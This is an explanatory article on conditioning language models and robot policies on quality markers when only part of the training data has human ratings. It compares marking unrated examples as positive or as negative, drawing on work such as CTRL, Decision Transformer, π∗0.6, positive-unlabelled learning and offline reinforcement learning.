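# Conditioning language models on preference markers when only part of the training data has human feedback

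## How training on preference markers works

Marker-conditioned training teaches a language model from both good and bad text. Each training example has a marker, a token or short phrase that indicates the quality of the text, and the model learns to predict the text given its marker. Markers are also called control tokens. After training, the model's operators put the marker for good text before every request, and the model writes the kind of text that followed that marker in training. Researchers call the method conditional training when they use it in pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a very large body of text, and conditional supervised fine-tuning when they use it later on a smaller set of prompts and responses.

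A marker indicates whether people approve of a text (positive) or disapprove of it (negative). Ideally, human raters would mark every example. In practice they rate only a small part of the data, so someone has to decide which marker to give the rest. Any choice involves an assumption about text that nobody has judged, and how much harm the assumption does depends on what a model learns from a marker.

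### What next-token training copies

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, the sum of −log p over all tokens in the training data, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The loss doesn't measure quality, so an insult or a broken piece of code counts as much as a careful answer. If 40 percent of the answers to a question in the data are bad, a perfectly trained model will answer that question badly 40 percent of the time. *Bridging the Gap*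 (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, attributes toxic, inaccurate and unhelpful output to this combination of scraped data and an objective that rewards likelihood.

The 40 percent is an average, and the prompt can move it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Writing f for the source, they split the prediction of an ordinary model into two factors:

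p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context), summed over the sources f.

The factor p(f | context) is the model's running estimate of where the text comes from, and whoever writes the context controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit are enough to make a Reddit-style continuation more likely. Similarly, if f stands for good or bad text, a prompt full of sloppy code makes sloppy code more likely to follow, even when the programmer wants good code. A model that receives f as an input doesn't need to estimate it and predicts from p(next token | context, f) directly.

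Markers let the bad text stay in the training set. One could instead delete it and train on the rest, but *Bridging the Gap* argues that the deleted examples may hold useful information. A clumsy or rude answer still contains grammar, facts and some evidence of what the question was about. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the result of deleting text depends on the cutoff, and that everything above the cutoff is then treated as equally good.

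### The loss, and where the marker goes

Let x be a prompt, y a response and m its marker. The loss for marker-conditioned training is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, m, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of each response and over all examples. The only change from ordinary fine-tuning is the m. Training under this loss teaches the model to write disapproved text as faithfully as approved text, each under its own marker. At generation one fixes m to the positive marker and samples the response token by token as usual. Li and colleagues describe a version with graded markers, in which they sort the responses by score into five groups of equal size, give each group a marker, and generate under the marker of the top group.

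A language model processes text from left to right, so a marker affects only what comes after it, and most designs put it early. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places the feedback before the user's instruction. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports substantially better results with a marker before every sentence or line than with one per document. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which trains robots, inserts the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" after the command and just before the robot's actions, so the marker affects only the actions. It also omits the marker at random during training, so the model can predict with or without it.

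*Safety Pretraining* (2025) breaks with this pattern by using what is in effect a negative marker without a positive counterpart. It inserts a tag at random positions in text that a safety scorer has flagged, in an amount equal to 5 percent of the text's length, and never adds the tag to safe text. Castillo and colleagues remove the signal from the text stream and process it in a separate part of their network. The part that writes text can read the signal but cannot change it, which makes the signal harder for a hostile prompt to override.

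Designs also differ in whether the loss covers the marker. If it does, the model learns to write markers and may produce one unprompted in the middle of a response. Loss masking avoids this by leaving certain tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but is not trained to produce them. The loss given above sums over response tokens only, so it masks both the prompt and the marker.

A marker can be a new token with no prior meaning or a phrase in plain language. Li and colleagues prefer phrases, such as an instruction to respond with a non-toxicity score above 0.85, because they say a pretrained model can already interpret such instructions to some extent. Luo and colleagues use whole comments, such as a remark that code is correct but slow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, incorporate the feedback into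 the instruction and train on the relabelled instruction.

### Origins

In text generation, the idea goes back to control codes. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and began each sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The same opening words then led to different text under different codes. "A knife" began a scene of terror under the horror code and a satisfied customer's report under the reviews code. Another code set a review's star rating. A code comes to represent whatever its training examples have in common, which may not be what its name suggests. Star ratings, for example, grade the product, so a five-star review can be badly written.

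A similar method appeared the same year in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Standard reinforcement learning methods predict rewards. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the program the desired reward as a command and using ordinary supervised training to teach it which actions had produced that reward in the past. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, developed a working algorithm from this proposal and found it competitive with established methods on some tasks.

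In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) then used the approach with the architecture of language models. Their model takes a sequence of desired returns (sums of future rewards), states and actions as input, and is trained to predict the actions. Training it to predict the returns as well did not improve results. In a small demonstration, they trained the model only on random walks through a graph. When they conditioned it on the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths.

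Conditioning on a marker can only help when the training data varies in quality, and Chen and colleagues' results on simulated walking robots fit this. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 67.6 on the Hopper task and plain imitation scored 63.9 when the data came from a single mediocre controller. When the data came from the whole training history of such a controller, including its early failures, the scores were 82.7 and 27.6. On the other two walking tasks, Decision Transformer also did much better than imitation with the mixed data, but no better with the uniform data. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data. On most tasks, the best of these cutoffs did about as well as Decision Transformer, though finding it required test runs that a real application might not allow.

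*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined control codes and return conditioning for language models. In each round, the current model writes responses, a scoring program grades them, and the responses are divided by score into equal groups, each with its own token. The model then trains on each response given its token, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and writes the next batch given the top group's token. With GPT-2, on prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 0.044. The program that graded the training samples also graded the test, which favors both methods, but human judges also found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, in 21 percent of paired comparisons versus 7 percent.

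Every training example in these systems had a marker. A web page comes with its source, a simulator outputs every reward, and a scoring program can grade any number of responses. Examples lack markers only when people have to provide the judgments.

### The general formula

What a model learns under each marker follows from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, m) ∝ p(y | x) · p(m | x, y).

Here p(y | x) is the distribution of responses to x in the training data, and p(m | x, y) is the chance that the response y carries the marker m. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses gives probabilities. Luo and colleagues derive this formula for written feedback, and Amin and colleagues use it for robot actions.

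Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A makes up 30 percent of the data and has the positive marker 90 percent of the time. Answer B makes up 70 percent and has it 30 percent of the time. Multiplying each answer's share by its chance of a positive marker gives 0.27 for A and 0.21 for B, so under the positive marker the model gives A 56 percent of the time and B 44 percent. Halving both chances, to 0.45 and 0.15, would not change this result. For a given mix of answers, only the ratio of these chances between answers to the same prompt matters, and much of the later discussion of unrated examples depends on this.

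The model can still produce answer B, because the positive marker yields every kind of text that received it, in proportion to how common each kind was. Li and colleagues make this their main criticism of Quark, since a model given the top marker imitates the average of the top group. They redefine the markers as thresholds, so that a response in the fourth of five groups can also serve as an example of "at least as good as the third". They acknowledge that the responses under the highest threshold are the same as before, so any gain must come from what the model learns at one threshold and applies at another. They report better results than standard fine-tuning on three tasks.

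Luo and colleagues link the formula to reinforcement learning by showing that the distribution under positive feedback maximises a familiar objective, the expected log-probability of positive feedback minus a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. Conditioning reaches this optimum through prediction alone if there is enough data and the model fits it exactly. Real models fall short of this and also generalise beyond their data, so the formula describes the target of training but does not guarantee the outcome.

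### Who gets rated

With human feedback, the marker on an example depends on whether anyone rated it and on what the rater thought. Let s(x, y) be the chance that the example was rated, and g(x, y) the chance that a rater approves of it. Approval is a matter of chance because people disagree about the same text. Every response then falls under one of three headings:

- rated and approved, with probability s · g
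- rated and disapproved, with probability s · (1 − g)
- unrated, with probability 1 − s

The three probabilities add up to one. Among the rated examples, responses with a positive marker occur in proportion to p(y | x) · s · g. If raters work through a random sample, s is the same for every response and cancels. Positive responses then occur in proportion to p(y | x) · g, which gives the distribution of text that people approve of. If a team chooses what to rate based on the text, s varies between responses and stays in the product. For example, if the team sends only suspicious-looking responses to its raters, the positive markers will end up only on suspicious-looking responses that the raters approved.

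If users press a product's feedback buttons mainly when an answer annoys them, the approval rate among those who rate understates g, even for a single fixed response. The formula s · g holds only if, for a given prompt and response, a user's opinion of the response doesn't affect whether they rate it.

### The example of 10,000 responses

Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses and can pay for 1,000 ratings. Raters judge a random 1,000, approving of 600 and disapproving of 400. Let q be the share of the 9,000 unrated responses that raters would have approved of. Because the sample was random, the best estimate of q is 0.6, or about 5,400 responses, with a sampling error of roughly three percentage points either way. The developer still doesn't know which responses those are. The rate could also vary by type of prompt, for example 0.9 for small talk and 0.3 for programming.

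The estimate of q would be biased if the rated examples were not chosen at random. Suppose people would approve of 6,000 of the 10,000 examples, but the raters see only 1,000 that a filter flagged, and they approve of 200. Applying that 20 percent rate to the 9,000 unrated examples would put q at 0.2, but the true value is 5,800 out of 9,000, or about 0.64.

A tenth is a large share of the training data to have rated. *Bridging the Gap* calls it infeasible in general to ask people about every output because of the money and time required, and Castillo and colleagues note that preference datasets are far smaller than the text used in pretraining. CTRL was trained on 140 GB of text, a small corpus by present standards, which comes to about 23 billion words at six bytes a word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 800 working years just to read it.

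The developer can handle the 9,000 unrated responses without reading them all. One option is to give them all the positive marker. Amin and colleagues do this with human operators' corrections to a robot's actions, on the assumption that such corrections are always good. Another is to give them all the negative marker, so that only responses people have rated as good count as good. A neutral marker can record that the quality is unknown, and leaving the marker off means much the same without needing an extra token. Each of these is a default rule, which treats every unrated example the same way. A learned rater, meaning a classifier or reward model trained on the 1,000 verdicts, can instead predict a marker for each response. The developer can also use the source of the text in place of a verdict. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses web addresses in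 a similar way, and reports that a model's output is less toxic when it generates text under Wikipedia's address.

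## Marking unrated examples as positive

The simplest default rule gives every unrated example the positive marker. Of the 10,000 responses, the 9,000 unrated ones and the 600 that raters approved receive the positive marker, and only the 400 that raters rejected receive the negative one. The rule assumes that unrated text is about as good as approved text, meaning that q is close to 1.

A developer might accept that assumption because it lets the model learn from 9,600 responses under the positive marker. These cover far more prompts, subjects and styles than the 600 approved ones. The rule also doesn't require a second model, a threshold or an estimate of q. A developer can apply it to an existing dataset immediately and change a response's marker only if someone complains about it.

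### How informative the positive marker is

A response has the positive marker if a rater approved of it or if nobody rated it. With s as the chance of a rating and g as the chance of approval, the probability of a positive marker is

s · g + (1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − g).

A response therefore loses the positive marker only when someone rates it and disapproves. Suppose that everyone would agree on which responses are good (g = 1) and which are bad (g = 0), and that raters see a random tenth of them. Good responses then always have the positive marker, and bad ones have it 90 percent of the time, so the marker multiplies the odds that a response is good by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Of the 9,600 positively marked responses, 6,000 (62.5 percent) are good, compared with 60 percent of the whole set. Rating half of the data would raise the factor to 2, and rating nine tenths would raise it to 10.

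Only the 400 rejections affect this result, because the rule would have given the 600 approved responses the positive marker even if nobody had rated them. A perfectly trained model generating under the positive marker would write just as it would if the developer had deleted the 400 rejected responses and trained on the rest without markers. The main argument against the rule is that it makes poor use of the ratings, even though it keeps the data.

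How good the positively marked text is depends mostly on q. If the raters did not see a random sample, q can be far from their 60 percent approval rate:

| q | Good responses in the whole set | Good responses among those marked positive | Share of all bad responses that raters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.0% | 34.4% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 47% |

At q = 0.95 there are only 850 bad responses, and the raters have found 400 of them. The rule then lowers the share of bad responses from 8.5 percent in the full dataset to 4.7 percent under the positive marker. At q = 0.3 it leaves 6,300 bad responses under that marker, and the model learns to reproduce them when prompted with it.

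The negative marker still appears only on responses that a rater rejected. If the raters saw a random sample, those 400 responses are representative of everything people would reject. The model therefore trains on a small but accurate sample of bad text, along with a much larger set of positive examples that includes some bad text.

When responses are clearly good or clearly bad, the rule can't do worse than training without markers, however the developer chooses what to rate. A good response always gets the positive marker, so the share of good text under that marker never falls below its share in the data. This guarantee fails when opinions differ. Suppose every response of one type is rated and 90 percent are approved, so 90 percent get the positive marker. Raters would approve only half the responses of a second type, but just one in ten is rated. Because the unrated responses are all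 marked positive, the second type gets the positive marker 95 percent of the time, more often than the type raters prefer.

### Web text

Scraped web pages fit the assumption badly, since nobody selected them for quality. The size of the corpus is a separate problem. In a year of full-time reading, 100 raters would get through only about 0.3 percent of a trillion words. If they read a random sample, good text would be only about 1.003 times as likely as bad text to get the positive marker. Nearly every page would have that marker, and a model conditioned on it would behave almost exactly like one trained without markers.

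Leaving most text untagged can work if all of it has been checked. In *Safety Pretraining*, a page has no warning tag only if an automatic scorer found nothing wrong with it. Under the positive default rule, however, a page usually has the positive marker because nobody rated it.

### What silence means in user logs

Logs from a deployed chatbot are harder to judge. Every response had a reader who could have complained. If dissatisfied users nearly always pressed the thumbs-down button, a missing rating would amount to approval, and marking unrated responses as positive would work well.

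Let g be the share of responses that are good and d the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down. A response keeps the positive marker unless its user is dissatisfied and presses thumbs-down, so the chance of a positive marker is 1 − d(1 − g). How often satisfied users press thumbs-up does not affect this chance. If 60 percent of the responses in a log are good, then the positively marked responses would be 94 percent good at d = 0.9, 75 percent good at d = 0.5 and 62 percent good at d = 0.08.

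The best available evidence points to the low end of that range. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's programmers. A random sample of 372 people who had made more than ten requests sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the assistant's responses, or 0.6 percent.

A user's next message often contains a reaction to the previous answer, so Nam and colleagues also had a language model classify the tone of each message. Of the 36,000 messages, about 7 percent (roughly 2,500) were negative, 1 percent were positive and 75 percent were neutral. The rest opened a conversation, so they had no answer to react to. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down on the responses that drew negative reactions, dissatisfied users would have pressed the button only 8 percent of the time.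 When two of the researchers checked a sample of the tone labels by hand, they agreed with 85 percent of the negative ones.

The same figures are consistent with a high q. If every neutral reply came from a satisfied user, about 92 percent of the responses that drew a reply would be good. This is plausible, since users have to write again to get a better answer but don't need to say thank you. But the researchers' own reading matched the labels in the neutral class only 75 percent of the time. The method also can't classify the last response in a conversation, because nobody replies to it. A user who stops there may have got what they wanted or given up. Users whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to come back in the next four (a correlation of 0.15), which suggests that some unhappy users leave without pressing a button.

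*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the Claude assistant, warns that users who click the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group who may react mainly to notably helpful or notably bad answers. The study doesn't measure this effect, but if the warning is right, most unrated responses are mediocre. A model trained under the positive default rule would then learn to treat mediocre responses as good.

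Users don't always express dissatisfaction, even when asked directly. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) had an automated interviewer ask people about the chatbots they had used and also collected their ratings. The ratings were much more favorable than the interview answers, and the two correlated only weakly. If disappointed users give decent ratings when asked, the absence of a thumbs-down is weak evidence of approval.

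Some answers without a rating still get feedback in the user's replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports 227 places in 74 conversations from LMSYS, a public collection, where the user's wording judged an answer. An earlier, less thorough annotation of nearly the same conversations found 107. The study calls such feedback noisy as a learning signal. It also considers whether users complain for reasons other than a poor answer, such as a badly written prompt of their own or a refusal by the model. Still, a developer with user logs can learn far more about q by reading the replies than by counting thumbs ratings.

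### Robot demonstrations and corrections

The rule is most likely to work on curated data, because somebody has already selected or produced each example with care. Its most developed use is in robotics, where people produce part of the training data by operating the robot. The company Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 model is a robot policy, a program that chooses a robot's actions. It is built around a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. It learns from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot throughout; from the robot's own attempts; and from corrections, in which a person takes over partway through an attempt.

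People judge only whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues use these judgements to train a value function, a second model that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. A stretch of actions has a high advantage if it brings success closer than predicted. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the positive text marker, and the rest get the negative one. When fine-tuning the policy for a particular task, the team usually sets the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts count as positive.

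Corrections are always marked positive without this test, which Amin and colleagues say they found useful. Elsewhere they are more cautious about assuming that experts always correct well. They write that taking over a moving robot is disruptive, and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality or improve finer points such as speed. They expect corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. For that purpose, a correction only has to be better than what the robot was about to do.

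When they fine-tune on demonstrations of a single task, they mark every demonstration positive, which gave slightly better results than labeling them with the value function. In pretraining, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, they mark only about 30 percent as positive. The threshold is relative to other demonstrations of the same task, so the other 70 percent are not necessarily bad. For folding T-shirts and shorts, high-quality demonstrations produced a reliable but slow policy, so they raised the threshold until only about 10 percent of the data counted as positive.

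With the full method, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. Success exceeded 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. None of these results isolates the effect of marking corrections as positive, and the robot also improved in tests without corrections. In a test on T-shirts and shorts, it learned only from its own attempts and completed 50 percent more per hour after two rounds. In another test without corrections, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 percent of the time. Box assembly used corrections in 360 of the 960 attempts in each round, and its hourly completions doubled after two rounds.

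### Later work on the always-positive marker

Several robot systems from 2026 keep the rule of marking corrections positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shops, does this whatever a correction's estimated advantage, so that the robot consistently learns how to recover from mistakes. Its threshold makes 40 percent of the dataset positive. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, compares against a version of the π∗0.6 method in which corrections always have the positive marker, even though other examples sometimes lose their markers at random during training. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) also marks all human-controlled segments positive, but it has no negative marker, so its other segments get either the positive marker or none.

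*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human corrections are reliable enough to mark as positive. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 40,000 steps of intervention. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and judged the interventions by its estimates of how promising each action was. By this measure, corrections were worse than human demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to success. People also often solved a task differently from the robot, for example by grasping an object from the other side. Marking such corrections positive can leave the robot with two incompatible solutions.

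In the same data, people took over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to single bad actions, so the robot could make several poor moves before anyone intervened. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one action, much like the silence of a chatbot user. Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by treating corrections as hints about what to try, not as actions to copy faithfully. The study is a small pilot in simulation, and its measure of quality depends on the reference policies.

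Corrections are probably least reliable just after the operator takes over. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots with jointed hands, divides each intervention into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. The operator, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, takes control of a robot that is already close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitate at first, or pull the hand back, before they make progress. *ROVE* trains a value function on all this data and uses it to determine which actions, including the operator's, are marked positive. A simpler method that imitated every correction did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

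Over three rounds, *ROVE* raised success at erasing a whiteboard from 45.0 to 80.0 percent and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7 to 86.7 percent. Its average success was higher than that of a π∗0.6-style baseline, but this does not settle the dispute over the marker, because the baseline also trained its value function differently. In addition, the baseline marked corrections positive only after the adaptation stage, so it already left out the most doubtful part of that practice.

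In another test in the paper, the value function treated recovery as starting at the moment of takeover instead of after the adaptation stage. Success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent, with the other settings equal. With 20 trials for each version, this is a difference of three successes, so it only weakly supports the argument that the first, hesitant moments of a takeover are poor examples.

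Demonstrations can have the same defect, as Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed with two real robots in *ALIGN*. For each task, they combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained deliberate mistakes and retries. Plain fine-tuning on the mixture treats every moment as equally worth imitating, just as the positive default rule would. It succeeded in 50.0 percent of trials at stacking bowls and 3.3 percent at hanging a key on a hook. With text markers assigned by a π∗0.6-style threshold, the success rates were 50.0 and 26.7 percent. With text markers predicted directly by a classifier, they were 70.0 and 40.0 percent.

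The thresholded markers missed many good moments, the opposite fault to that of the positive default. On bowl stacking, 98 percent of the moments they marked positive were good, but they marked only 71 percent of the good moments positive. The new classifier raised that share to 79 percent with almost no loss in accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached their best results, 90.0 and 56.7 percent, by also feeding the marker into every layer of the network that produces the actions. Each of these two results comes from 30 trials, and the team cautions that the results do not prove that the two changes help independently.

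These demonstrations were deliberately bad, so an ordinary curated set would have a higher q. Written demonstrations may fit the assumption even better because a writer, unlike a robot operator who fumbles a grasp, can revise an answer before submitting it.

*HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the positive marker for new human data but changes how people produce it. The operator performs the task with a handheld gripper while the current policy predicts what it would have done. When the two differ greatly, the operator records a new demonstration from that point. All of these recordings get the positive marker, but only the 30 percent of the original demonstrations with the highest estimated advantage do. Nobody has to take over a failing robot, so the hesitant phase that was a problem in *ROVE* should not arise. The method improved on plain fine-tuning in four real tasks, although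 the selection of new data probably accounts for some of the gain.

Physical Intelligence has since moved to more detailed markers in a successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which learns from demonstrations of uneven quality, including failures. Human annotators score the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and label the segments in which the robot made a mistake. The prompt also includes how long the attempt took. At run time, the operators ask for high quality, high speed and no mistakes. Demonstrations are no longer treated as good just because a person produced them, but people now have to annotate them. Ai and colleagues report that this detail lets the model learn from mixed data without losing performance. But more categories do not always help. When Wang and colleagues added a third, neutral class to their text markers, success at hanging the key fell from 40.0 to 20.0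 percent.

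## Marking unrated examples as negative

The opposite default gives the negative marker to everything that no rater has approved. In the running example, the 600 approved responses get the positive marker, and the 400 rejected and 9,000 unrated responses get the negative one. This labeling is accurate only if q is close to 0, meaning that unrated text is about as bad as text people reject. In the example q is 0.6, but the mislabeling does little harm to the positive marker, which is the one the model will be given when it generates text.

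### Why the positive marker keeps its meaning

A response now gets the positive marker only if someone rates it and approves of it, which happens with probability s · g. If the raters saw a random sample, s cancels, as explained earlier, and the positive marker stands for text that people approve of. The marker's meaning depends on how the raters' sample was chosen but not on the share q, so it stays the same however wrong the developer is about the unrated text.

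In the example, all 600 positively marked responses are good, compared with 62.5 percent under the positive default. The 5,400 good responses that the raters missed are now under the negative marker, where they make up 57.4 percent of the 9,400 responses, close to the 60 percent in the whole dataset. The negative marker therefore carries almost no information about quality, and a model conditioned on it would write much as it would without markers. This matters little if nobody generates under the negative marker, but more for guidance, which relies on the difference between the model's predictions under the two markers.

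The more serious problem is that only 600 examples show the model what to write under the positive marker. With perfect training, the model would respond to that marker as if it had been trained on those 600 responses alone. The other 9,400 can help only by teaching the model things it applies under both markers, such as grammar, facts and the usual form of an answer. Positive examples can be much scarcer in real feedback. In the logs of Google's coding assistant, at most about 200 responses would have the positive marker, and fewer if some of the ratings were complaints.

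The approved examples also cover few prompts. Differences in s between prompts cancel because the formula compares responses to the same prompt. But if raters only read answers about cooking, every answer about programming gets the negative marker. With no positive examples about programming, the formula is undefined there under the positive marker, and the model has to extrapolate from the marker's effect on answers about cooking.

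### When the rating was selective

The cancellation fails when the chance of a rating depends on the response. Suppose half of the 10,000 responses are short and half are long, and 60 percent of each kind are good. To save time, the raters read 1,000 short responses and no long ones, so s is 0.2 for short responses and 0 for long ones. They approve of 600, and all 3,000 good long responses get the negative marker. Because only good short responses get the positive marker, a model generating under it will keep its answers short even when the user needs a long one.

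The effect is smaller when the selection is less extreme. If the raters read 750 short responses and 250 long ones, the positive marker goes to 450 short and 150 long responses. Short responses then make up half of the good text but three quarters of the positively marked text. A developer who knows what share of each group was rated, 15 percent of short responses and 5 percent of long ones, can correct this by counting each approved long response three times in the loss. Weighting can't correct the first case because it has no approved long responses.

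Users' selective use of thumbs-up buttons may even help. If they press thumbs-up mainly for notably good answers, as suspected in the study of Claude conversations, the positive marker picks out answers that are better than merely acceptable. But thumbs-up ratings could equally favour answers that are quick to check or that agree with the user. A developer can't easily tell which of these the marker reflects without ratings of a random sample to compare against.

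### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Under this rule, the 400 rejections have no effect, because the rejected responses would have had the negative marker anyway. The data are effectively some examples known to be good and many others of unknown quality. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name "learning from positive and unlabelled data".

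Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, faced this problem with a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They wanted a classifier to find more such proteins in a general protein collection, but nobody had compiled a list of proteins that were not involved. They could not treat every protein missing from the database as a negative example, because the classifier was meant to find the ones that belonged there.

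They assumed that every positive example had the same chance c of being labelled, whatever its other features. They called this the "selected completely at random" assumption. It follows that

chance of a label = c · chance of being positive.

One can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples, treating the unlabelled ones as negative, and divide its output by c. Even without c, the classifier ranks examples correctly, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order.

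In the running example c is 0.1, because the raters found 600 of the 6,000 good responses. A classifier trained to predict the positive marker should never output more than about 0.1. If it outputs 0.06 for a response, the response has a 60 percent chance of being good. For an example that has no label, Elkan and Noto derive a slightly lower figure, because the missing label is itself weak evidence against it. With h for the classifier's output, the chance that an unlabelled example is positive is

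(1 − c)/c · h/(1 − h).

With c = 0.1 and h = 0.06, this gives 0.574, the same as before. They suggest including each unlabelled example twice in the training data, as a positive with this weight and as a negative with one minus this weight.

The estimate of c is the classifier's average output over labelled examples held back from training. In a synthetic test with a true c of 0.2, the estimate was 0.193. The method relies on labelled examples being recognisably positive. If raters disagree, or the classifier can't tell good responses from bad ones, the estimate is too low. For example, if the classifier outputs 0.06 for every response, the estimate of c is 0.06, and the correction would then classify every response as good. A developer who sent a random tenth of the data to raters doesn't need to estimate c, because it is known to be 0.1.

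For the protein test they used 2,453 records from the database and 4,906 from the general collection. Earlier manual work had shown that 348 of the latter were positive. A classifier trained on the true labels reached an F1 score (which combines missed positives and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.947. The double-entry method reached 0.942 without the true labels, and the best earlier method reached 0.928. This test was easier than language-model data usually is, because about 88 percent of the positives had labels and only 7 percent of the unlabelled records were positive. In the running example, those figures are 10 and 57 percent.

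A classifier needs the division by c because its output should be the probability that an example is good, but a language model generating under the positive marker doesn't, because a constant factor cancels. Marking unrated examples as negative therefore depends on the same assumption as Elkan and Noto's formula, that c is the same for all good examples, and fails if c varies among them.

The assumption that labelled positives are a random sample of all positives often fails, according to Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. They say that most positive and unlabelled data suffer from selection bias, for example because people label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obvious. Their method builds the labelling mechanism into the training loss, and they report better classifiers even when the mechanism is unknown. In *Learning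 from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) let the chance of a label depend on some recorded attributes of an example. This would cover labelling that depends on answer length, as long as some short and some long answers were rated. These corrections require assumptions of their own. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing approaches either must estimate the chance of a label for each example or restrict the labelling mechanism too tightly.

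### Zero rewards in offline reinforcement learning

The best-known experiments with a negative default come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on a fixed log of past behaviour. Each record in the log contains a situation, the action taken, what happened next and a reward. When many of the rewards are missing, one can train a model to predict them. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler method, which they called unlabeled data sharing (UDS). They gave every unrated record a reward of zero, the lowest possible, and added these records to the rated ones. They then ran a standard conservative algorithm, which penalizes actions that are rare in the log, on the combined data.

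Let z be a situation together with an action, r(z) its true reward, and f(z) the share of its records that have a rating. When unrated records are assigned a reward of zero, the average recorded reward for z is f(z) · r(z), which has the same form as s · g. If raters saw a random sample of the log, f is the same for every z, so all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy does not change.

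When f varies, the zeros do harm, and Yu and colleagues weigh this harm against the benefit of having more data. They prove that, with high probability,

return of the learned policy ≥ return of the policy behind the log − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement,

where the log includes the unrated records. The last term is what the algorithm gains by choosing better actions than the log did. The reward bias is

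1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d_log(z) − d_new(z)] · (1 − f(z)) · r(z),

where d_log(z) and d_new(z) are how often z occurs in the log and under the learned policy. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. A term in the sum is large when z has a high true reward, few ratings, and a learned policy that avoids it. In other words, the bias measures how far the false zeros have driven the policy away from good behaviour that nobody rated.

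Sampling error comes from seeing too few examples of what each action leads to, so adding unrated records reduces it. In the bound, sampling error grows with the square of the number of steps, while the bias grows only linearly. Unrated data should therefore be most useful in long tasks with few ratings.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot also used in the Decision Transformer experiments, with 10,000 rated records and about a million unrated ones. An expert again scores about 100. The column for selected records shows results for a variant that keeps an unrated record only if its estimated value is high compared with the rated data.

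| Rated data | Unrated data | Rated data only | UDS | UDS, selected records | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| mediocre | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| mediocre | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | mediocre | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
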